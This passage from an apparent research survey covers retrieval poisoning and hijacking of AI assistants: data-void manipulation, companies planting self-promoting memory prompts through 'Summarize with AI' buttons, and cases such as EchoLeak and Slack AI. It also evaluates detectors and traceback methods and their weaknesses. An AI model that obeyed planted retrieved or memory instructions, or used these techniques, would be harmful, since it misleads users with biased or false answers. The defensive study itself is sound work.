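Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said later that month that forums often offer useful first-hand advice but can also contain jokes and trolling. Google restricted the use of forum content in answers where it might mislead people. Reid attributed the advice about rocks instead to what search engineers call a data void. Hardly any serious page discusses how many rocks a person should eat, so a satirical article had almost no competition.

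Someone can create the same conditions on purpose by writing about a subject that no other page covers. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website with an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and put himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search tools were repeating the ranking to users, although Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as genuine.

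Germain's page contained a false claim and needed no hidden instructions. A real search system also had to find, index and rank the page, which are steps that most laboratory studies skip. But no other page ranked journalists at this activity, so the test does not show that a new page could overturn an answer that many established sites support. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added correct passages to their benchmark, every attack became much weaker.

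Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, reported in June that other researchers had similarly influenced AI answers by manipulating public web content. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will cite them. Much of it is ordinary marketing, which is hard to distinguish from hijacking because a company that publishes an accurate page about its product wants the page to be retrieved as much as an attacker does.

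### Recommendations planted in assistants' memory

The clearest evidence of people manipulating assistants for their own benefit comes from Microsoft (2026). Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts intended to make an assistant remember a company favourably. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services.

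The manipulation usually starts with a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's web page. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The visible purpose is to summarise the page, but the request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that note, it may favour the company in later conversations unrelated to the page.

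The text therefore enters through the user's side of the conversation, not through a search, and becomes a retrieval hijack only when the assistant later retrieves the saved note. This gives the company an advantage over someone who hides instructions in a web page, because the assistant receives the request as if the user had typed it. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved documents would not block this route.

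Most of the prompts that Microsoft published ask the assistant to treat a website as an authority on some subject. The most aggressive ones inserted complete advertising copy, with a list of product features. One came from a security vendor. Microsoft found that every case involved a real business rather than criminals or hackers. The buttons are easy to add with free tools, which their makers advertise as a way to improve a company's visibility in AI answers.

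Microsoft's figures do not show how often the manipulation worked, because the company did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the notes, or how many recommendations changed. Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories. It also noted that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred.

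The number of companies is probably an undercount. The researchers looked at links in email, so they would miss a button that appeared only on a website. Microsoft recommends that security teams search for terms including "remember", "trusted" and "cite", but such a search could miss a prompt that avoided those words. The sample also can't be used to estimate what share of all companies do this, because Microsoft gives no total for the links or companies it examined.

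Even a saved note may have little effect on most conversations, because models in the *Hidden in Memory* tests seldom retrieved false memories for unrelated requests. A note praising a financial website would therefore have the most effect when the user asks about money, and those are the conversations the company wants to influence.

Microsoft illustrated the danger with a hypothetical finance director who commits millions to a supplier after an assistant recommends it, and with hypothetical examples about children's games and cryptocurrency. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes another hypothetical scenario, from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page leads an assistant to recommend a false travel agency a month later. TechRadar adds that people have demonstrated such attacks on several commercial assistants,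 but neither TechRadar nor Microsoft identifies anyone who lost money.

### What incident counts leave out

The largest count of reported problems comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that ranks common security risks. OWASP (2026) used incident data for the first time in its latest list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them into categories.

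The category closest to retrieval hijacking, "vector and embedding weaknesses", ranks ninth according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by another security company. The summary does not give the category's share of the 6,639 incidents. That share cannot be inferred from the rank, because three-quarters of each risk's score comes from a vote among security practitioners and only a quarter from the incident data.

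Incident counts and votes can differ widely. Prompt injection ranks first overall but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, while misinformation had many incidents and few votes. The ninth place for vector and embedding weaknesses could therefore reflect a modest number of incidents, or very few incidents and moderate concern among voters.

Even an exact share would not give the number of hijacks. SC Media reports that the category covers poisoned search results as well as the theft of information from embeddings and poor separation between different customers' data. Many hijacks would also fall under other categories. For example, EchoLeak is a prompt injection, and the advice to put glue on pizza is misinformation.

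According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP argues that public databases record few successful prompt injections because companies work hard to stop them. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences work. That may be partly true, but the count alone cannot confirm it, because it would also be low if attackers seldom tried or if successful attacks went unnoticed.

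A hijack enters an incident database only if someone notices that the answer is wrong, traces the error to a retrieved text instead of blaming the model, and reports it in enough detail. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a poisoned passage changes 10,000 answers. If users notice 5% of the errors, investigators trace 10% of those to the passage, and companies report 10% of the traced cases, the database receives five reports.

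Hijacks that change facts or recommendations are especially likely to go unreported. An employee who reads that the deadline for travel expenses is 10 days may file early and never learn that it was 60. Another may decide on day 20 that it is too late to claim. Neither has any reason to report a security problem. A person who accepts a planted recommendation may be satisfied with the product and never learn that a competitor's was better. Stolen data or an unauthorised payment is more likely to leave a trace.

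Some records also describe flaws that are not known to have harmed anyone. Vulnerability databases list software weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak has its own entry but no known victims, while another entry might represent thousands of attacks. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, also describes a flaw that Salesforce patched without finding any theft.

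The details of an entry can also be wrong. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), whose text is labeled as AI-generated, reports that more than 50 companies were involved, but Microsoft counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

### The attackers' access compared with laboratory studies

Laboratory studies usually start with the poisoned text already in the corpus, but in the product cases the attacker needed an ordinary way to put it there.

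| Setting | How the text got in | What the attacker knew | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG experiments | Researchers added it to the corpus | The exact question | Ask that question |
| AgentPoison experiments | Researchers added it to the agent's memory | The embedding model | Include a trigger phrase |
| Shared document in Copilot | Employee saved and shared a file | The topic | Ask about the topic |
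| EchoLeak | Outsider sent an email | How the product handled emails and links | Ask a question that retrieved the email |
| Slack AI | Member posted in a public channel | What kind of secret a user might ask for | Ask for it, then click a link |
| Invented hot dog ranking | Journalist published a web page | The topic | Ask about the topic |
| Planted recommendations | Company added a button to a web page | Which assistants accept filled-in requests | Click the button |

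The attackers in the product cases had less technical knowledge than many laboratory attackers. Plain sentences were enough for their attacks, which needed neither the retriever's parameters nor optimised strings of tokens like those in Phantom. White-box results are therefore a poor guide to the products in these cases.

The attackers also did not have to predict the exact question. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out, comparing their attack with PoisonedRAG, that Eve's report applied to any question about jacket sales. The difficulty of getting planted documents retrieved limited Clop and Teglia's attacks on whole topics, but retrieval may be easier in a company's files, where only a few documents may deal with a particular product or password.

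In other respects, attacking a product was harder. Copilot already had filters against injected instructions, whereas many laboratory systems have no defences. The attackers also could not choose the prompt, how many documents the system retrieved, or which documents competed with theirs. However, they could keep adjusting an attack until it worked and then publish the successful version, so a published demonstration shows that at least one attempt succeeded, but not how many failed.

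The cases also differ in how much an attacker could achieve with a false statement alone. When Eve's document contained only false data, Copilot reported both the true and the false sales figures. It left out the true figures only after Eve added an instruction. The invented ranking of journalists needed no instruction because there was no true ranking to leave out. Better resistance to injected instructions should therefore help most when the system also retrieves reliable evidence, and do little when only the attacker's page answers the question.

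The Copilot and Slack demonstrations date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the vendors have since changed those products. Newer models also resist planted instructions better, according to tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. But customers pay for these products partly because of the permissions that made the attacks possible. A workplace assistant is useful because it can read a colleague's report, a stranger's email and a private message, and it can still place all three in the same prompt.

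## Tests of methods that detect and trace poisoned passages

Operators who cannot keep every poisoned passage out of a corpus can try to detect those that get in during retrieval, or trace them after a user reports a wrong answer. Researchers usually judge these methods by their detection rate, the share of poisoned cases they flag, and their false-positive rate, the share of clean cases they wrongly flag. A case may be a passage, a prompt or an answer, so rates in different papers often measure different things. None of these methods offers a guarantee like that of RobustRAG's certified aggregation.

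### Groups of similar passages

An attacker who plants five passages for one question usually makes them all support the same false answer, so their embeddings tend to lie close together. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 900 attacked questions. In 896 of them, the planted passages were closer on average to one another than to the clean ones.

GuardRAG uses this pattern to remove suspicious passages before the generator reads them:

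1. The system retrieves ten passages instead of five and deletes near-copies.
2. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between consecutive values. The middle of that gap becomes the cut-off for grouping passages. If the cut-off is above a fixed limit of about 0.70, the system forms no groups.
3. It scores every group of three or more passages and removes the one with the highest score.

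The score is

S = cos(q, μ) · log(n + 1) · 1/(σ + ε),

where q is the question's embedding, μ is the group's average embedding, n is the number of passages in the group, σ is their average distance from μ, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Large, tight groups that closely match the question therefore score highest.

One test question asked what title a football statistics body gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The correct answer was "World's Best Goalkeeper", but five planted passages gave the title as "World's Best Defender". The distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.32 to 0.36 for the planted passages and 0.61 to 0.95 for the other five, which put the cut-off at 0.49. GuardRAG grouped the five planted passages and removed them, and the generator answered correctly.

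Jiao and colleagues tested three attacks on 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with five planted passages per question. GuardRAG removed 87% to 100% of the planted passages that the system retrieved and 0% to 10% of the clean ones.

It removed more clean text when there was no attack, 11.4% of passages. These rates are shares of passages. At most about 27% of the clean questions lost a group, because grouping removed an average of 0.8 passages per question and each removed group had at least three passages.

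GuardRAG has more trouble with clean passages that agree with one another. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the clean text, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. Storing the same fact in several documents helped against poisoning in RAG Security Bench, but it could therefore make GuardRAG less reliable.

GuardRAG also cannot remove a group of one or two passages. A lone poisoned passage, such as CorruptRAG's, stays in the prompt unless it is grouped with at least two others.

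TrustRAG (2025) also finds suspicious passages by grouping their embeddings, but it adds a check of how much wording the passages share, to avoid discarding clean passages along with poisoned ones.

### A second search to check the answers

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks for disagreement between answers instead of similarity between passages. The system first discards passages that share unusually few or many words with the question. The generator then answers from each remaining passage separately, and the system uses each answer to write a new search query. The new searches exclude the passages that produced those answers. Finally, the generator filters out conflicting or unsupported claims from the new results and combines the rest with its own knowledge.

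The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions per set, with five planted passages per question drawn from three attacks. Each pair gives the percentage of correct answers, then the attack success rate.

| Question set | No retrieval, correct answers | Ordinary RAG | TrustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56 | 10 / 88 | 45 / 21 | 57 / 14 |
| Natural Questions | 81 | 30 / 64 | 68 / 13 | 77 / 5 |
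| MS MARCO | 82 | 36 / 66 | 75 / 14 | 80 / 10 |

The MS MARCO figures for ordinary RAG add up to 102%, which is impossible under the paper's formal definition of a successful attack, so small differences in this table mean little.

ShieldRAG greatly reduced the attacks' success, but it answered only about as accurately as Llama did without any documents. TrustRAG was less accurate. On these questions, an operator under heavy attack could have done about as well by switching retrieval off. Switching it off would not help with questions about private facts, such as the expense deadline.

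Wei and colleagues measured final answers, so they report no detection or false-positive rates for either system. In a separate HotpotQA test, an average of 1.07 of the five planted passages per question got through ShieldRAG's word filter. The second search still returned poisoned text for 56% of questions.

### Activations inside the generator

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, trained a classifier to recognise poisoned answers from these numbers. They attacked RAG systems, recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, and labelled each example as poisoned or correct. They then trained a small neural network on groups of three examples to minimise

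max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m, 0),

where D is the distance between two examples in the network's output, a and p have the same label, n has the other label, and m is a fixed margin. This training moves examples with the same label closer together. In use, RevPRAG gives each new answer the label of the nearest of 100 saved examples.

Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG on three question sets with five models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. It detected 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. RevPRAG does not depend on agreement between passages, and on HotpotQA it still detected 97% to 99% of poisoned answers when the attacker planted only one passage.

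These rates cover only two kinds of answer: the attacker's answer from a poisoned prompt and a correct answer from a clean one. A deployed system also gives wrong answers without being attacked, and the false-positive rate does not measure how often RevPRAG would flag those as attacks.

A later comparison, *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026), found RevPRAG much less accurate, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.75. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned case a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tests included failed attacks and used only questions that require several facts, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect RevPRAG's original rates to carry over to a different system.

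### Attention concentrated on one passage

Ren and colleagues first compared the model's confidence in poisoned and clean answers. The model gave higher average probabilities to the tokens of poisoned answers, so a monitor that flags uncertain answers would miss many attacks.

Their detector, D-SCAN, uses attention instead, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. D-SCAN adds up the attention on each passage, divides by the passage's length and converts the results into shares w₁ to w_K that add up to one. It then calculates the entropy,

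H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ,

which is high when attention is evenly spread and low when it is concentrated. With five passages, equal shares give an entropy of 1.61. If one passage has 80% of the attention and the others have 5% each, it falls to 0.78. A linear classifier combines this figure with other measures of how attention is distributed across passages and tokens.

The researchers tested equal numbers of clean and poisoned prompts, making each poisoned prompt by replacing two of its five retrieved passages with PoisonedRAG passages. The table compares D-SCAN with asking another language model, Qwen2.5 7B, whether the prompt is poisoned. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected.

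| Question set | D-SCAN, ten answers (AUC / F1) | D-SCAN, one answer (AUC / F1) | Qwen2.5 7B (AUC / F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| MuSiQue | 0.91 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.83 |

D-SCAN's best results require the generator to answer each question ten times. With one answer per question, its F1 was lower than Qwen's on all three sets, though its AUC was slightly higher.

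The paper does not report a detection rate and a false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, and they cannot be calculated from F1 alone. When half the cases are poisoned, F1 = 2d/(d + f + 1), where d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. An F1 of 0.86 could mean 80% detection with 7% false positives, or 95% detection with 26% false positives.

D-SCAN also worked when the attack failed to change the answer, so it could warn an operator before an attacker succeeds. But Ren and colleagues tested only questions whose clean answers draw on several passages. In the expense example, only passage C states the true deadline, so a model answering correctly might also concentrate its attention on one passage.

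### Words that recur across passages

TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for the same influential word in several passages. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin an answer. For a token with embedding xᵢ, the influence is

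‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖,

where y is the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:" and x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of all the passage's tokens. The formula gives the size of the effect that a small change in xᵢ would have on the log-probability of that phrase.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. In the balanced setting, it keeps a word or phrase only if it appears in at least four of the five retrieved passages. It then measures influence again, using each remaining phrase in place of y, and raises an alarm if a token from that phrase is among the three most influential in at least three passages. The phrase that triggers the alarm is often the attacker's chosen answer, which gives an investigator a starting point.

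Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six open models, using the PoisonedRAG questions. They report detection rates above 90% and false-positive rates below 10%, but in different settings. In the balanced setting, TRACE detected 88.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean prompts, averaged over three of the models.

These attacks filled all five retrieved places with poisoned passages. The table shows the balanced setting with fewer of them.

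| Poisoned passages among the five | TRACE raised an alarm | TRACE named the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.1% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 23.0% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 13.2% | – |

TRACE works less well when only one passage is poisoned, because the false answer does not recur. In the expense example, only passage E mentions "10 days", so that phrase cannot reach the required count of four. With one poisoned passage, TRACE raised fewer alarms than on clean prompts, so an alarm was not evidence of an attack.

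Looser settings raised TRACE's alarm rate with one poisoned passage to 68.4%, but it identified the attacker's answer in only 7.6% of cases, so something else probably triggered most of those alarms. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks with few passages are also less likely to succeed, but CorruptRAG succeeded on more than 80% of questions with one passage.

TRACE can also flag clean passages that agree with each other. The researchers collected 17 clean prompts in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE flagged them in 39.2% of tests. Retrieving more text without changing the settings raised the false-positive rate to 58.3% with ten passages and 84.8% with twenty, because words had more chances to recur.

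### Tracing a reported answer to a passage

Traceback starts with a known wrong answer, so the investigator knows what to look for. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a traceback method called RAGForensics. It reruns the system's search on the reported question and asks a language model whether each retrieved passage encourages the reported answer. It sets aside the passages that do, searches again, and stops once it has found as many acceptable passages as the system normally retrieves.

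Suppose an employee reports that the assistant gave 10 days as the deadline for travel claims. The search returns E, A and B, and the model flags E because it supports "10 days". The next search leaves out E and returns A, B and C. None of these supports the reported answer, so the process stops, and the assistant can find the 60-day deadline again.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on 50 successful attacks for each combination of three attack methods and three question sets. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it found 96.8% to 100% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the clean ones. Chen and colleagues found that, with three smaller open models, RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% of attacks.

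RAGForensics instructs its judge to ignore whether the reported answer is correct and consider only whether the passage supports it. If an employee mistakenly reported "60 days" as an error, RAGForensics would probably flag passage C. Someone therefore needs to check the facts before deleting a flagged passage.

RAGForensics can also separate some ordinary errors from attacks. It sets the flagged passages aside and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer appears, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the generator caused the error. They note that the system cannot trace attacks that cause random wrong answers, because those answers are not tied to a particular planted claim.

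### Tracing an answer to a phrase

Deleting a whole passage to remove one false sentence may also remove useful text. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) introduces RAGCharacter, a method designed to find the words within a passage that caused a wrong answer. It requires a log of the exact prompt and answer. It hides parts of that prompt and reruns the generator to see whether the wrong answer disappears.

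In the researchers' example, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the system answers "Sydney". It had retrieved three passages. One correctly names Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a poisoned one says that Sydney is the capital. The traceback proceeds as follows:

1. RAGCharacter finds the highest-ranked passage that contains "Sydney", hides that word and reruns the generator. If the wrong answer disappears, it can stop.
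2. If not, it hides whole passages one at a time. Hiding the poisoned passage has the largest effect on the answer.
3. It hides the sentences of that passage one at a time and finds that the false claim about the capital matters most.
4. It repeatedly shortens the hidden text, keeping the shortest piece whose removal still stops the wrong answer.

The passage about the largest city contains the word "Sydney" but contradicts the false claim, so searching for the wrong answer is not enough to identify poisoned passages.

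Cui and Liu tested five attacks on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how much the text it highlighted overlapped with the planted claim. RAGCharacter's average score over four open models ranged from 0.77 to 0.98, depending on the attack and question set. A version of RAGForensics that they adapted to highlight short phrases scored 0.28 to 0.72.

The false-positive rate, the share of highlighted characters that fall outside the planted claim, ranged from 0% to 23% when averaged over the six models tested. It does not measure how often RAGCharacter would blame clean text for an ordinary mistake.

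RAGCharacter outputs both a phrase that matches the wrong answer and the shortest text whose removal stops that answer, but the overlap scores cover only the matching phrase. The scores also exclude refusals, which contain no false answer to match. GPT-5-mini declined to answer in 88% to 97% of the attacked tests, so the scores for that model are based on few cases.

### Access and cost

RevPRAG, D-SCAN and TRACE need activations, attention or gradients from inside the generator, so they require open weights or the cooperation of the model's provider. The other methods work with closed models, which customers can query without access to the weights.

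| Method | Main cost | Works with a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| GuardRAG | Embedding and grouping ten passages, with no extra generator calls | Yes |
| TrustRAG | Three generator calls, about twice the time of ordinary RAG | Yes |
| ShieldRAG | Nine generator calls on average, almost five times the time | Yes |
| RevPRAG | About 2 milliseconds per answer, after training on labelled attacks | No |
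| D-SCAN | Training a linear classifier, and ten answers per question for the best results | No |
| TRACE | 1 to 9 seconds per question | No |
| RAGForensics | One model call per passage, or 5 to 17 seconds per question in Chen and colleagues' test | Yes |
| RAGCharacter | Up to 22 reruns per round to test passages, sentences and phrases, plus a few to shorten the result | Yes |

The times are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and models. RAGForensics and RAGCharacter can take longer per case because they run only after a report, whereas the other methods process every question.

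Attackers who adapt to a detection method can lower its detection rate.

### Why most alarms would be false

Many of these tests use similar numbers of poisoned and clean cases. In a real system, poisoned queries may be extremely rare, in which case even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose a system answers a million queries, of which 100 are poisoned. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 95 of the poisoned queries. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean ones, or 9,999. Only 0.9% of its 10,094 alarms are real. In a test with equal numbers of clean and poisoned queries, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

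In general, the share of alarms that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of queries that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The table applies this to the same million queries, assuming that the published rates carry over.

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 95% detection, 1% false positives | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
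| RevPRAG, best result: 99.9%, 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| RevPRAG, highest false-positive rate: 97.0%, 7.0% | 97 | 69,993 | 0.1% |
| TRACE, balanced setting: 88.1%, 13.2% | 88 | about 132,000 | 0.07% |

A detector with a 95% detection rate would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 clean queries, for half its alarms to be real. None of these papers reports a rate that low for whole prompts or answers, and a few hundred clean cases are too few to measure one.

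A method's error rate can look lower per passage than per query. If a method wrongly flags 2% of clean passages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one passage in about 10% of prompts with five clean passages (1 − 0.98⁵).

At five minutes per alarm, staff would need about 840 hours to investigate the 10,094 alarms in the first example. If the system instead blocked every flagged answer, almost 10,000 users with clean queries would get no answer.

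A second check can reduce false alarms. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first check, about 90 true and 100 false alarms would remain. GuardRAG and TRACE would be a poor pair, because clean passages that agree with one another can trigger both. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screen before further checks, partly because of this base-rate problem.

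User reports also raise the share of poisoned cases among those an operator examines. Suppose users report 1,000 wrong answers and poisoned passages caused 50 of them. A traceback method that detected 95% of those 50 and wrongly blamed clean text for 1% of the others would produce about 48 true alarms and 10 false ones. It would miss any planted answer that no user recognised as wrong.

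## Monitoring practices for systems in use

Operators who monitor a system for hijacks look for unexpected changes in its behaviour. They first need a baseline, a record of how the system behaves when nobody is attacking it. The generator's behaviour without retrieved documents is a poor baseline, because ordinary documents also change how the generator behaves.

### How ordinary documents change behaviour

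In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety tests. Each model answered from its own knowledge, then again with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia in the prompt. In the main retrieval setting, the researchers told the model to use only those paragraphs. They planted nothing in the corpus. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, with separate figures for prompts whose five paragraphs were all safe and prompts with at least one unsafe paragraph.

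| Model | No retrieval | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
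| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |

Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's overall rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Unsafe documents appeared for only 5.3% of questions, and 81.8% of its unsafe answers came from prompts that contained only safe documents. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it.

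An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Some models used harmless information for harmful purposes, such as drawing on a document about police GPS trackers to advise on evading pursuit. Others added harmful details from their training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training does not carry over well to prompts that ask a model to summarise sources.

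The prompts with and without retrieval also contained different instructions, so the documents may not explain the whole increase. They probably explain part of it, because the models tended to give more unsafe answers when given more documents.

A low rate of unsafe answers can be misleading. Gemma 7B looked safe with retrieval, but in a separate test it refused 22.2% of harmless questions, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. It was bad at using documents, so it was less able to draw harmful answers from them.

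In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more closely. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles. The models received either no documents, a set that included the article with the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model produced the harmful answer from the article.

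| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The researchers also counted replies that at least two of three safety classifiers flagged as unsafe. By that measure, documents on the same topic made Qwen clearly less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe, while the other three models gave about as many unsafe replies as at baseline, or fewer. Every model behaved most safely with random documents, partly because the models replied that the documents did not contain the answer.

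The two studies therefore got different results for how often harmless documents on a related topic make a model less safe. They used different models, questions and classifiers, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their test only once. Both found that the effect depends on the model, so an operator who changes the generator needs a new baseline. A single ordinary encyclopedia article raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 6.4% to 41.3%, so even a large change in behaviour does not prove that an attack occurred.

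Retrieval can also change an assistant's tone. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives the example of a user who feels overwhelmed by student debt. Before the developer adds retrieval, the assistant acknowledges the stress and suggests repayment plans based on income. Afterwards, it tells the user to pay the loans off quickly and cut other spending. OWASP calls this "behavior alteration" and advises operators to monitor for it. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that checking facts is not enough, because a checker could mark both answers as accurate.

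A useful baseline is the same system's answers with its usual documents and instructions, judged in the same way each time. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, the classifier ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and scams, while the classifier WildGuard flagged 16.2% of the same answers. An operator who switched classifiers could mistake the difference for a change in the assistant.

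### What published guidance covers

Security organisations have described the attack in more detail than ways to detect it. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry on retrieval attacks, *RAG Poisoning*, covers planted documents that contain false information, injected instructions or false search entries. MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that connects attacks to defences through the files and other digital objects that each one affects. D3FEND lists no such objects for this attack yet.

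PromptRiskDB, a public database that reproduces the ATLAS entry, also links no defence to the attack, although it may be less up to date than MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). PromptRiskDB's *Monitoring and Maintenance AI Mitigations* does list logging of AI systems among its general defences.

MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report*, which builds on ATLAS and on standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to choose security controls that match the level of risk. OWASP (2026) also links the risks in its latest list to NIST and ATLAS material. These links help a company fit retrieval attacks into its existing security procedures, but they are not evidence that the procedures catch such attacks.

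The security blogger Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data Poisoning and Knowledge-Base Contamination"), summarises two relevant entries in OWASP's 2026 list. One covers how untrusted content enters and stays in the data a system relies on, and the other covers manipulation of the search itself, for example through similarity scores or filters. An operator therefore needs records of both what the corpus contains and what the system retrieves from it.

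*RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest operating plan. It adapts ordinary practices for running software to systems whose documents change constantly. Its framework is conceptual, illustrated with two systems, a tax assistant and a tool for scientists. The table lists the main monitoring practices, including some from other sources, with the evidence for each.

| Practice | What it could reveal | Evidence |
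|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof retrieval logs | Which passages reached which users, and when | Expert judgement |
| Source and version records | Who added or changed a passage | Expert judgement |
| Alerts on changed search results | A new passage that displaces established ones | A vendor's own evaluation |
| Fixed test questions | An answer that changes after an update | Expert judgement |
| Answers with and without retrieval | Behaviour that the documents cause | Experiments with ordinary documents |
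| Review of user reports | Errors that users recognise | Expert judgement, plus experiments on tracing reported answers |

*Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) assesses the risks to a RAG system using ATLAS and OWASP's list, then ranks controls by how much they should disrupt an attacker. This ranking is a structured form of expert judgement. It can help an operator decide where to start, but it does not measure how many hijacks a control would catch.

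### Logs and version records

OWASP advises operators to keep detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. Xu and colleagues recommend recording every question and answer, along with each component's inputs and outputs. For the expense assistant, a complete entry would include the employee, the time, the question, the retrieved passages with their scores and versions, the final prompt and the answer.

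A log of answers would show only that the assistant had started to say "10 days". The retrieval log would also show that passage E had replaced passage C in the prompt. This record matters most when the assistant hides or omits its source, as Slack AI did in PromptArmor's first demonstration. Methods that trace a wrong answer to a particular phrase also need the exact prompt.

The log has to be tamper-proof because the attacker may be an employee with access to company systems. It also needs strict access controls, since it combines private questions and confidential documents. It must stay outside the corpus, or the assistant could retrieve the poisoned text from the log after the operator has deleted the original.

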